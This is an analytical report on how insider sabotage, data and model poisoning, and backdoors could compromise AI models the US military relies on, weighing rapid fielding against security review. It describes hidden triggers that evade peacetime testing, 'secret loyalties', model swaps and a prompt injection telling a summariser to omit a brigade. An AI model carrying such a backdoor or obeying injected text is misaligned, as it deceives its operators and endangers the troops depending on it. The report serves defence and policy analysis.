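# Insider sabotage and poisoned models as risks to military use of AI

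## How military AI is built and where it can be tampered with

Armed forces use AI models to summarise intelligence, write software, plan logistics and identify objects in drone images. Private companies build most of these models, using more data and code than anyone can fully check. Someone who works for a developer, or who can plant material where a developer will collect it, might make a model fail or misbehave when armed forces are relying on it.

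An AI model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit the examples in the training data. Unlike conventional software, the model contains no programmer-written instructions that a reviewer could read. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that poisoned examples can therefore bias a model without leaving an obvious trace in the finished system.

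People who work on the problem disagree about what defence ministries should do. Some would field AI quickly and deal with faults as they arise, some want a security review first, and others would restrict who may supply it. Much of the disagreement is about where tampering can happen and who could do it.

### Backdoors, triggers and a hypothetical drone

A hypothetical drone's camera feeds an image recogniser, a model that draws a box around each vehicle in view and labels it as, say, a truck, tank or ambulance. The recogniser works well in every trial. But when a vehicle has a certain mark on its roof, such as a white ring with a bar across it, the recogniser draws no box, and an operator who relies on the boxes misses the vehicle. Banerjee and Aarne give a similar example, a drone that works normally until it encounters a visual marker on the battlefield.

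The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the input that activates it, here the ring, is called the trigger. A trigger can also be a word or a whole situation. For example, a coding model might write subtle flaws into software only when the context indicates that it is working for the US government. An attacker can reduce the risk of discovery by requiring two conditions at once, since the developer's own tests are unlikely to meet both.

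An attacker can insert a backdoor through data poisoning or model poisoning. Data poisoning means putting chosen examples into the data a model learns from. Model poisoning means altering the model's weights or its training process. An engineer who adds doctored pictures to the training set is poisoning the data, while one who rewrites the training program to reward missed vehicles, or replaces the finished file, is poisoning the model. The drone may behave identically in either case, but the two methods require different access, and data poisoning sometimes requires none.

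Attackers can also have different aims. Model sabotage makes a model generally worse or less reliable, so that the recogniser misses one vehicle in five, whatever is painted on the roof. Model subversion makes a model serve the attacker while seeming to work normally, as with the ring painted on the roof. Banerjee and Aarne expect performance tests to catch most sabotage, because the damage shows up on all kinds of inputs. They worry more about subversion, and most about what they call secret loyalties, where a model pursues an attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger. They judged that existing models could not yet do this but might soon.

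### From collected data to a fielded system

A developer begins by collecting data. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn from text and code, while image recognisers learn from pictures with captions or labels. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of learning, uses mostly material from the public internet. The developer's staff choose the sources and write filters to remove junk, but anyone who can publish a web page or upload code to a public repository can contribute to the training data.

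An outsider could try to poison the drone's training data by posting thousands of aerial photographs of ring-marked vehicles with captions that describe an empty road. Banerjee and Aarne call this method "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the poison survives filtering, whether the developer selects it, or whether it has the intended effect. The army's own later training might also remove the false association, though this is less likely if the new images never show the ring. Such attacks do sometimes work. Banerjee and Aarne report that a lone security researcher planted a way around the safety guardrails of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Inside knowledge improves the odds. In their opening scenario, spies steal engineers' credentials, work out how a company's filters operate, and then flood public repositories with text that will pass them.

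Post-training, the next stage, shapes the model's behaviour with much smaller and mostly private data, such as model answers written by people or ratings of the model's own attempts. The developer's researchers, and any outside firms that write and rate examples for them, could alter the examples, the ratings or the scoring rule. Banerjee and Aarne think attacks may succeed more often at this stage, since an insider can read the data filters and design poisoned examples to get past them. They also think companies probably vet this data less strictly than web data, though they offer no measurements. Outsiders could also attack this stage if the company trains on user feedback, because a group of users could coax out bad answers and give them a thumbs-up.

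A general model contains little information about a particular army's vehicles, forms or jargon, so someone has to adapt it. One way is to train it further on military data, which changes its weights. Another is to leave the weights unchanged and connect the model to military documents and tools, with standing instructions on how to use them. More kinds of people have access at this stage than at any other: company engineers, the contractors who fit models into larger systems, labelling firms and the military's own staff.

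Contract records show how closely these groups work together. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit against the Pentagon. Under the contracts, AI companies built prototypes that became the basis of tools now running on classified networks. One document, which The Intercept (2026) reported separately, described a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both said this was not the final contract, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, though the later agreement still refers to mission-focused models. The existence of custom versions matters more here than the contract's wording, because the public has no chance to notice odd behaviour in a model that only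 one customer uses.

Someone could also plant malicious data in the military's own sources that feed a model. An official of the Pentagon's AI office told a conference in October 2026 that leaders expect every component to share and expose its data, and the office's data work spans 800 sources, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Units also build their own agents, which are models set up to carry out a task in several steps. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a Pentagon team that built one alongside soldiers in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. Whoever writes an agent's instructions or chooses its documents can alter what it does without changing the model's weights.

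In the drone's case, a data labeller could act during adaptation. The labeller draws boxes around vehicles in military footage, and the recogniser learns from the boxes. Leaving the box off every ring-marked truck would teach the recogniser to ignore trucks with that mark, and each omission would look like a tired worker's mistake. But a labeller usually can't change the footage, so the trigger would have to be something already in it, perhaps a particular pattern of tarpaulin, unless an accomplice drove marked trucks under the cameras.

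An engineer with access to the training set and the training program has fewer difficulties. The engineer could paste the ring into existing pictures, delete the matching labels, run some extra training and test the result. If the recogniser ignores the ring and its ordinary scores have not changed, the engineer knows the attack has worked, which an outsider never gets to confirm.

The finished model then has to reach a government network. Cloud operators, system administrators and contractors handle the file of weights and the software that runs it. An official must first grant an authorization to operate (ATO), the formal US decision that a system's security risk is acceptable. The Pentagon also sorts cloud services by Impact Level. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified data, and levels 6 and 7 cover the classified networks. These levels measure how well an environment protects the data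 in it, not what a model learned before it arrived.

During delivery, an attacker could replace the genuine file with a poisoned one, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. They recommend checksums, which are short values computed from a file that change if the file changes, with a signature at each stage of development. A matching checksum shows that the army has the file its supplier signed, but the checksum will also match if the supplier's copy was already poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude edits, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, because developers save snapshots during training and would notice a sudden loss of performance compared with them. That reasoning holds for crude edits but is less reassuring about a short extra round of training that teaches the model one narrow habit.

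A supplier can have nearly all of these opportunities to tamper. The company that sells the recogniser, or the general model underneath it, chooses the data, employs the engineers and ships the file, and the army may never see any of the training pictures. The drone ignores the ring whether the company acted on purpose, acted under pressure from a government, or did not know that someone had broken into its systems.

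Updates reopen the earlier stages to tampering. A supplier could deliver a clean recogniser, let the army test it for months, and add the backdoor in a later version that those tests did not cover. *Corporate AI as the Military's Weakest Link* (2026), an opinion essay in Small Wars Journal, complains that training data, update cycles and security are all outside direct military control. The essay focuses mainly on careless habits among users, but its point about updates applies even more strongly to tampering.

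### Theft, error and prompt injection

Theft of a model's weights is one of several problems that resemble tampering but need different remedies. In information security terms, copying a model breaches confidentiality (keeping secrets) but not integrity (keeping things unaltered). Theft requires permission to read a file, while tampering requires a way to change the file or what goes into it. Theft can still help with tampering, because an attacker could practise on the stolen copy. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering, and they argue that integrity has had much less attention than confidentiality.

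The recogniser may miss vehicles by accident, for example in fog or under camouflage nets that its training pictures lacked. Testers can estimate how often this happens by running enough trials in realistic conditions. But even a thousand trials will not reveal a backdoor if none of them includes the ring, because the recogniser works normally without it. Sabotage also looks like poor workmanship from outside. Investigators who find a recogniser missing one vehicle in five may not be able to tell whether someone sabotaged it or a batch of its training pictures was badly labelled.

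Prompt injection manipulates a finished model through its inputs. For example, an AI assistant summarising a captured document might follow an instruction hidden in the text to leave out a certain brigade. The model's weights are unchanged, and it will summarise the next document correctly. Image recognisers have a similar weakness, because a pattern designed to confuse them can work even on a model that nobody has tampered with. If such a pattern were on a vehicle, the effect would look the same to the drone's operator as the effect of the ring. An army can defend against prompt injection by screening inputs and limiting what a model may do with them, but a backdoor stays in the weights until someone retrains or replaces the model.

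### What the United States has adopted

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, then called CDAO, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026, both cleared to Impact Level 5.

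GenAI.mil had more than 1.3 million users in May, according to a Pentagon figure that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted in a letter to the defence secretary. By early July it had almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. On 22 September a senior official again said 1.7 million, out of 3 million personnel, with about half a million using generative AI nearly every day. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, adds that about 80,000 people in the department used such tools when the second Trump administration began. Within two days of the official's statement, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The official's figure was probably out of date, and 2 million is the better current estimate.

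On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. It left out Anthropic, with which it was in dispute over limits on military use. Warren's letter says the technology will go onto networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The eight companies may supply fewer than eight independent models, because several of them mainly sell chips or cloud computing, and Reflection, as Warren noted in July, had yet to release a model publicly.

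A large organisation therefore relies on a few models, and a backdoor in any one of them would reach every unit that uses it. The Pentagon has been even more exposed. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September 2026 that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was concerned about a supplier falling behind its competitors, but the argument also applies to one that an enemy has penetrated. The same episode roughly indicates how long it takes to replace a model. About six months after the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products off its systems, Michael estimated that the transfer of classified work was about 90% complete. An army that found a backdoor would want to move faster, and it would also have to recheck whatever the model had written in the meantime.

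Using several suppliers limits how far one poisoned model can spread, but it also gives an attacker more companies to target, each with its own engineers and labelling contractors. It offers only limited protection against an outsider who plants pages online, because competing developers train on much of the same public internet and the same pages could end up in several models.

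## The case for fielding first

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has made the fullest official case for putting AI into service quickly and fixing it in use. He set it out in the AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Three days later he presented the strategy in a speech in Texas, transcribed in the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. His central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its builders and users intend.

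In June President Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Air Force Secretary Troy Meink tells his leaders to "dismantle barriers" in his department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, former Pentagon officials Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argue that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race, but they call the choice between speed and responsible use a "false dichotomy".

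### How the January memorandum works

Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects". They are meant to show that the Pentagon can deliver quickly and to produce computing capacity, data and policies that other programmes can reuse.

- Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
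- Ender's Foundry builds AI-enabled simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant concerns deterrence, and the public description is too vague to show what it will build.
- GenAI.mil is meant to reach the whole workforce, at every classification level.
- Enterprise Agents works out how to build and deploy agents for office work.

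Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress every month and had six months to give users a first demonstration. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the same model. The Pentagon's AI office ranks all the projects by speed and impact. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the demonstrations and had made no statement about the projects' status.

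To clear obstacles, Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. It meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements, which are rules set by the Pentagon rather than Congress. Suppose a unit wants a new model, but a testing office insists on six weeks of trials. The unit can take the dispute to the board, which can waive the trials if only Pentagon policy requires them. The board can't waive the duties in the 2026 NDAA, which include setting a department-wide policy on threats such as model tampering and supply chain attacks (Courtney 2026). In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, also points out that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. It does not create a standing route for one service to accept a model that another has approved.

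The memorandum lists ATOs, testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, alongside restrictions on data sharing and slow contracting. In the speech, Hegseth said the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He told anyone who wanted to block progress to work somewhere else. Under that pressure, a tester who suspects tampering but can't yet prove it would find it harder to delay a model. Hegseth also wants rapid "reciprocity" for ATOs, under which one office accepts another's authorization instead of repeating the work. This saves time, but if the first office misses a backdoor, the offices that rely on its authorization will miss it too.

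The best-known provision is the 30-day rule. Hegseth directed the AI office to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that it "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for choosing future models. Read strictly, the rule requires the department to be able to deploy a new model within a month, but not to install every one. Kane and Chaudhry read it as a requirement to adopt. They also attribute a one-month mandate to Trump's June memorandum, though its public text has no such deadline. On either reading, reviewers get about a month unless they see the model before its release, and Courtney reports that authorizations to operate (ATOs) routinely take several months. Deliveries have been slower in practice. Hegseth said in January that Grok would join GenAI.mil later that month, but Vincent dates its arrival to 31 August.

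### The premises, and what tampering does to them

Hegseth starts from the claim that rivals are moving fast. He contrasts an American "peacetime science fair" with their "wartime arms race" but gives no figures for how quickly other armed forces are adopting AI. Plumb and Horowitz also say Chinese adoption is accelerating but do not measure it. They expect this because China subsidises its AI companies, steals intellectual property and can use American technology. Those are also reasons to worry about tampering, because a state that can break into a developer's network to copy a model may sometimes be able to alter one, although that takes more access. If rivals are in a wartime race, they are also more likely to attempt sabotage.

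He then argues that the advantage goes to whoever learns fastest from use. No one can predict everything a general-purpose model will be good for in a brigade headquarters, so soldiers have to try it. Hegseth wants feedback "within days not years" and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. Plumb and Horowitz cite a programme to modernise military operations centres, in which officers worked directly with engineers. It produced a minimum working version in eighteen months and went into use around the world six months later. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, think competition depends more on how broadly a military integrates a technology than on who fields the most advanced system first.

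The possibility of tampering doesn't refute this premise, because a force can learn a great deal from a backdoored model that works normally until a war. But rapid updates give an insider more chances to tamper and leave testers less time to examine each version.

Hegseth's third premise is that delay leads to deaths and weakens deterrence. He spoke of parents who want their enlisted children armed "right now, not a decade from now". Kane and Chaudhry report that in the first 24 hours of the 2026 American campaign against Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. A headquarters still waiting for such a tool would presumably have needed more people or more time.

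At that pace, though, a subverted model could do a lot of harm before anyone noticed. A model that left one kind of air-defence site off the target list could distort a whole day's strikes and endanger the pilots who relied on the list. Sabotage could also weaken deterrence, which depends on what the enemy believes. An adversary that has planted a backdoor has reason to expect part of the opposing force to fail, and may be more willing to fight.

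The case for fielding first assumes that people find and fix flaws faster in service than on paper, and this is the premise most vulnerable to tampering. Hegseth complained at SpaceX that a department which never accepts failure never learns. He has a good case for ordinary defects, because test ranges can't reproduce every kind of dust, jargon or camouflage, and many users will run into problems that a test team never imagined. Use in the field should also expose most model sabotage. But the method only works if failures are visible, as a rocket explosion is, and nobody notices a backdoor while it is dormant.

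### Triggers that wait for a war

An attacker with a working backdoor has good reason to leave it unused in peacetime, because using it risks discovery and making a drone miss a truck during an exercise achieves very little. On the first day of a war, the same backdoor could hide an armoured column. Years of trouble-free service are therefore weak evidence that the model is safe from this kind of attack, and this is the main objection to fielding first.

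The difficulty is partly statistical. Suppose the recogniser from the earlier drone example makes no mistakes in 3,000 peacetime sightings. A recogniser that missed one vehicle in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of doing that (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times), so testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But the calculation assumes that wartime sightings will resemble the peacetime ones, which will be false if the enemy paints rings on its trucks.

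A good record also shouldn't make anyone less suspicious of a backdoor. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 2% chance that the recogniser has one triggered by a ring. A backdoored recogniser would perform as well as a clean one as long as no ring appeared, so after a perfect year the officer should still put the chance at 2%. Wide use helps only if users might meet the trigger by accident. With so many users, a common word would probably come up, but an attacker can choose something much rarer.

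Waiting is risky for the attacker as well, because the backdoor has to survive every update until the war begins. A force that changes models every few months may discard it without knowing it was there. This is a point in favour of Hegseth's 30-day rule. The argument is weaker if the attacker can poison each new version, as an engineer who stays with the supplier might, or if the poison is in military training data, because the armed forces may use the same labelled footage to adapt one model after another.

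Hegseth's comparison of risks does not address any of this, and he did not mention poisoned models or sabotage in the public memorandum or the speech. The phrase "imperfect alignment" suggests scattered faults that a force can absorb while it improves. An attacker, however, can make many systems fail together when they are needed most.

Trump's June memorandum partly fills the gap. He told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. He also required testing for integrity. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, sees the policy as requiring speed and safeguards together, in his part of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. But the timing still favours speed, because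 Trump gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods, and much of the department was already using GenAI.mil by then.

### Old models and unapproved tools

Fielding new models quickly may also improve security. Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", mainly because newer ones are more capable. Attackers have also had longer to study an old model's weaknesses, and a newer one may resist prompt injections that worked on its predecessor. If approval is slow, staff who can use a better model at home than at work will be tempted to paste official material into it. Trump ordered agencies to close this gap between what is available to the public and to national security staff.

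The Pentagon has since tightened its rules on unapproved tools. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September, that forbids staff to put non-public code, configuration scripts or schematics into any generative AI service that runs outside the department's systems or that it has not approved for its personnel. Staff are more likely to obey this ban if the approved tools are good, which is a fair argument for supplying them promptly.

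Approved tools also make it easier to recover from an attack. Under the same instruction, software teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If someone later found a backdoor in a coding model, engineers could use those records to find the programs it had helped write. Teams must also treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", and a human must approve changes to functions critical to security or safety. These precautions offer some protection even when no one knows whether the model has been subverted. They are less reliable against a subverted model that writes subtle flaws, and they would be hard to apply to a list of 1,000 targets produced in a day.

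Comparing an old model to unpatched software can also mislead. A software patch usually changes a small amount of code to close a known hole. A new model may come from a new training run on new data, so it could contain a backdoor that its predecessor lacked. If the Pentagon deploys it within 30 days, outside researchers will have had only a few weeks to examine it. Updating quickly is therefore a better defence against known weaknesses than against tampering.

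### Several suppliers and quick replacement

Even if peacetime use won't expose a dormant trigger, supporters of fielding first can argue that the damage will be limited. With many users, somebody may notice odd behaviour early and warn the rest. One poisoned model does not disable a whole force that uses several suppliers. If officials can replace a model quickly, an attacker may get to use the backdoor only once.

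The Pentagon has made the most progress on the number of suppliers, with eight agreements for classified work. Nguyen describes bringing in rival companies quickly as a hedge against any one of them becoming a choke point. Units could also run two models on the same images and have a person check wherever they disagree. That would catch the missing truck if the second model did not share the backdoor. Running two models also costs more and takes time, and the eight agreements do not mean that anyone compares the models' answers.

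Hegseth ordered programme managers to buy modular systems so that components could be replaced quickly, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to fit a new component without the original contractor's help. The removal of Anthropic's products suggests the Pentagon is far from that goal. According to Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026), officials gave contractors 180 days to remove them but allowed exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists". A contracts lawyer told Reuters that most suppliers would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain.

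A force that discovered a backdoor could act before that paperwork was finished. It could switch off the affected model and accept worse service for a time, or return to an earlier version if it had kept one it trusted. But the campaign against Iran involved 13,000 strikes in 38 days, so even a replacement that took a few weeks might come too late. Modular systems could cut the change to hours, but only if units had installed a spare model and checked it for tampering before the fighting began.

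## The case for security review before fielding

Supporters of security review want every model checked for tampering before a unit relies on it, and they regard the check as part of fielding. *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a law comment from George Washington University, criticises Hegseth's January memorandum for treating oversight and speed as a zero-sum trade. It argues that governance has gone "from a baseline into a negotiable exception" now that a board can waive checks that no law requires. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) accept that AI may be useful in war but want evidence that each tool is safe and effective. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand take the same general view.

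Some supporters of rapid adoption agree with part of this. Plumb and Horowitz defend the Pentagon's guardrails, including human oversight, as protection against catastrophic risks. In Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*, Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, welcomes quick experiments provided they don't break things in live operations. The dispute is over whether testers should have to justify holding a model back, as under Hegseth's approach, or the programme should have to justify letting it through, as supporters of review think.

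### Why check first

Peacetime use reveals little about a backdoor designed to activate only in war, so reviewers have to look at how the supplier made the model. The supplier holds most of the evidence they need, such as where the training pictures came from and who edited the training program. A buyer has the most power to demand this evidence before signing the contract. Toh and Ayoub warn that the military may be unable to test or secure a system when the vendor keeps control of key parts. They point to the F-35 fighter, where an early decision to leave maintenance to Lockheed Martin has made it hard for the Pentagon to oversee repairs and control costs. An army that adopts a recogniser before asking for its training records could become similarly dependent on its supplier.

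Those records may also need close reading, because an intruder with an engineer's login would appear in them as that engineer. Eoyang says Chinese hacking campaigns such as Volt Typhoon have succeeded by using legitimate users' stolen credentials, and she thinks attackers could do the same at companies that train and tailor military models.

A compromised model can also spread quickly. Removing one from a platform as widely used as GenAI.mil could take months, as removing Anthropic's products did, while a review before fielding might take weeks.

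The Army's augmented-reality headset suggests how expensive it can be to discover a problem late, although nobody tampered with it. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion. According to Toh and Ayoub, auditors found a year later that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing the headset in battle. By 2023 the programme had cost around $1.5 billion, and a congressman revealed that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment. A backdoor would be harder to find than discomfort, which soldiers can report when asked.

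Supporters of review also worry that waivers will go to the systems that matter most, because officials have little reason to seek one for a tool that nobody urgently needs. Attackers have good reason to target the same urgent systems. Policies before Hegseth's memorandum also allowed exceptions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior leaders to review certain systems but lets them skip the review for an "urgent military need", which it does not define. The department disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had ever had to go through that review. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on national security AI let agencies waive safeguards that would seriously impede critical operations, for a year at a time but with no limit on renewals. An important system could escape review under these rules, though the rules alone don't show how often that happens.

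Deciding when a waiver is safe takes experienced staff, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them. According to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*, it cut roughly 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, about 10% of the total, and federal auditors found that it had not assessed the effects. *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the gap between the power to waive rules and the capacity to oversee the results will widen as the acquisition workforce shrinks.

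### What a review consists of

A full review of the drone's image recogniser would have several parts, of which security authorization is the closest to a formal gate. According to DoD's guide to managing AI cybersecurity risk (2025), the computers and software hosting a model need an authorization to operate (ATO), but the model itself does not. Instead, a team assesses the model and adds its findings to the host system's file, including who supplied the model, how they trained it, and the results of scans and tests. Adding a model to an already authorized system typically does not require a new authorization. The authorizing official can refuse, or can accept known weaknesses and record a plan for fixing them.

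For the drone, this process should establish who can log in to the ground station and whether the recogniser's file has changed since the supplier signed it. The scans mostly check for catalogued software flaws, and no catalogue lists a recogniser ignoring trucks with a white ring on the roof.

In developmental testing, engineers check whether each part meets its specification while they are still building the system. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the finished system in realistic conditions. Results can differ greatly between the two. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that image-recognition tools developed under the Pentagon's Maven project correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% of the time in snow. Soldiers did so 84% of the time. If a recogniser is already that unreliable, a saboteur could make it slightly worse without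 anyone noticing, unless testers had measured an earlier version in the same conditions.

A red team, a group that plays the attacker, could paint marks on vehicles to look for one that makes the recogniser fail, but is unlikely to guess the right mark. It may learn more by attacking the supplier's process. With the supplier's consent, the team could slip a harmless backdoor into a copy of the training data and see whether the supplier's staff notice. If nobody does, the army knows that a real attacker might also succeed.

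Reviewers can then bring the results together in an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim of safety. Engineers write similar documents for railways and nuclear plants. The main claim for the drone might be that a convoy can safely rely on the recogniser to warn of vehicles ahead. Several smaller claims would have to support it:

- The recogniser finds enough vehicles in realistic conditions. Operational trials support this, but only for the weather, terrain and camouflage that the testers tried.
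- The file on the drone is the one that the supplier tested. Signatures and checksums support this.
- Nobody secretly altered the data or the training program. Access logs, a rule that two people must approve each change, and a second team's relabelling of sample pictures all support this. Two insiders working together could still defeat the approval rule.
- The convoy can cope if the recogniser fails. An exercise in which organisers secretly switch off some warnings would test this.

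A critic can challenge each claim in the argument separately. If the supplier won't release its access logs, the third claim has little evidence to support it, and a good score in the trials doesn't supply that evidence. The commander can see this gap in the written argument but couldn't see it from a single pass mark.

### The Pentagon's lifecycle approach

The Pentagon had been moving towards checks at every stage of a system's life. It adopted Responsible AI principles in 2020. A year later its Defense Innovation Unit, which works with technology companies, turned them into guidelines with worksheets for vendors. The worksheets included a question about how a vendor would prevent someone from manipulating its model.

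Toh and Ayoub describe a 2022 review in which the unit found that contractors' answers tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked. The department also lacked the staff and tools to check compliance. The unit took the guidelines off its website in 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone still follows them. *Governance as a "Blocker"* adds that Hegseth's memorandum redefines "Responsible AI" in ways that depart from the earlier lifecycle framework.

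The AI cybersecurity guide, dated 14 July 2025, deals with tampering more directly. DoD lists poisoned datasets and compromised commercial products among the risks of buying AI, and warns that weak controls could let in backdoors. Buyers should ask for documents showing where the data came from and put security standards into contracts. During development, teams should check the integrity of models, review code and limit access to the training environment. Once a model is in use, they should watch for departures from its trained behaviour and repeat supplier checks with each update, which is a partial defence against backdoors added that way.

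But the guide is mostly advice. Each part of the department may carry out the requirements in its own way, and the guide does not apply to systems already in operation. It also says there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough.

Ten weeks later, on 24 September, the Department of War (2025) announced a replacement for the Risk Management Framework, on which the guide is based. The new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct is built around continuous monitoring and automation. Officials had spent months promising to "blow up" the old system, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, but the change may be less dramatic than that. A chart in DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* matches the new phases to the old steps, including assessment and authorization, and in August 2026 the Pentagon's AI office still listed the old instruction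 among its resources. The guide's individual checks could carry over to the new system, but a programme manager might reasonably wonder which rules apply.

### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office oversees realistic testing of major weapons and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and to end contractor support within a week. He said an internal review had found redundant functions, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*.

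GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, breaks down the authorised civilian posts by area.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
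| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the office's civilian staffing before the order differ. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office employed 82 civilians, while a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a GAO figure of 126 authorised posts. Depending on the count, the order removed 63% to 76% of the civilian posts. According to the letter, the budget cut was almost 80%.

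The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Part of the drop came from programmes that had finished testing, merged or ended, rather than from staff cuts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months. As of February 2026 they were overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track purchasing route, and they worried that the armed services might use that route to avoid required tests. GAO identified a greater risk of undocumented faults, but no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

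The effect on detecting tampering is mixed. The cyber assessment team, probably the one best placed to look for it, had nearly returned to its earlier size by January. The land warfare staff had not, leaving fewer specialists to notice if a recogniser became worse at finding trucks. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies. By 31 July 2026, the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website.

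### Objections to review

Critics can fairly say that much security review has been paperwork. *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management* (Sivesind, 2025) describes how the old framework relied heavily on static checklists, and the vendors' incomplete worksheets support the complaint. Reviewers may also lack independence. Toh and Ayoub note that the Pentagon relied on Scale AI, one of its own language-model vendors, to develop a framework for testing such models.

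Some inspections do find serious faults. In September 2025 an Army memo described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system built by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. The Army could not control what users saw or did, which left the system vulnerable to insiders as well as outside attackers. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately. The example supports having reviewers examine the system itself rather than collect forms about it.

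Speed is a harder problem. If a review takes four months and a supplier releases a model every two, the army will always get results for a version that has already been replaced. One answer is to review the supplier's process thoroughly and then examine only what changes in each release. The guide allows for something similar through continuous authorization, which relies on constant monitoring instead of occasional inspections. This saves a lot of time, but if an insider corrupts the process after it has been reviewed, the earlier approval will still cover every later version.

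Testers can also join a programme earlier, as GAO advised the Pentagon in December 2025. According to the letter from Warren's office, the department had not acted on any of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the cuts to the test office could slow programmes, because a short-staffed office takes longer to do the tests the law still requires.

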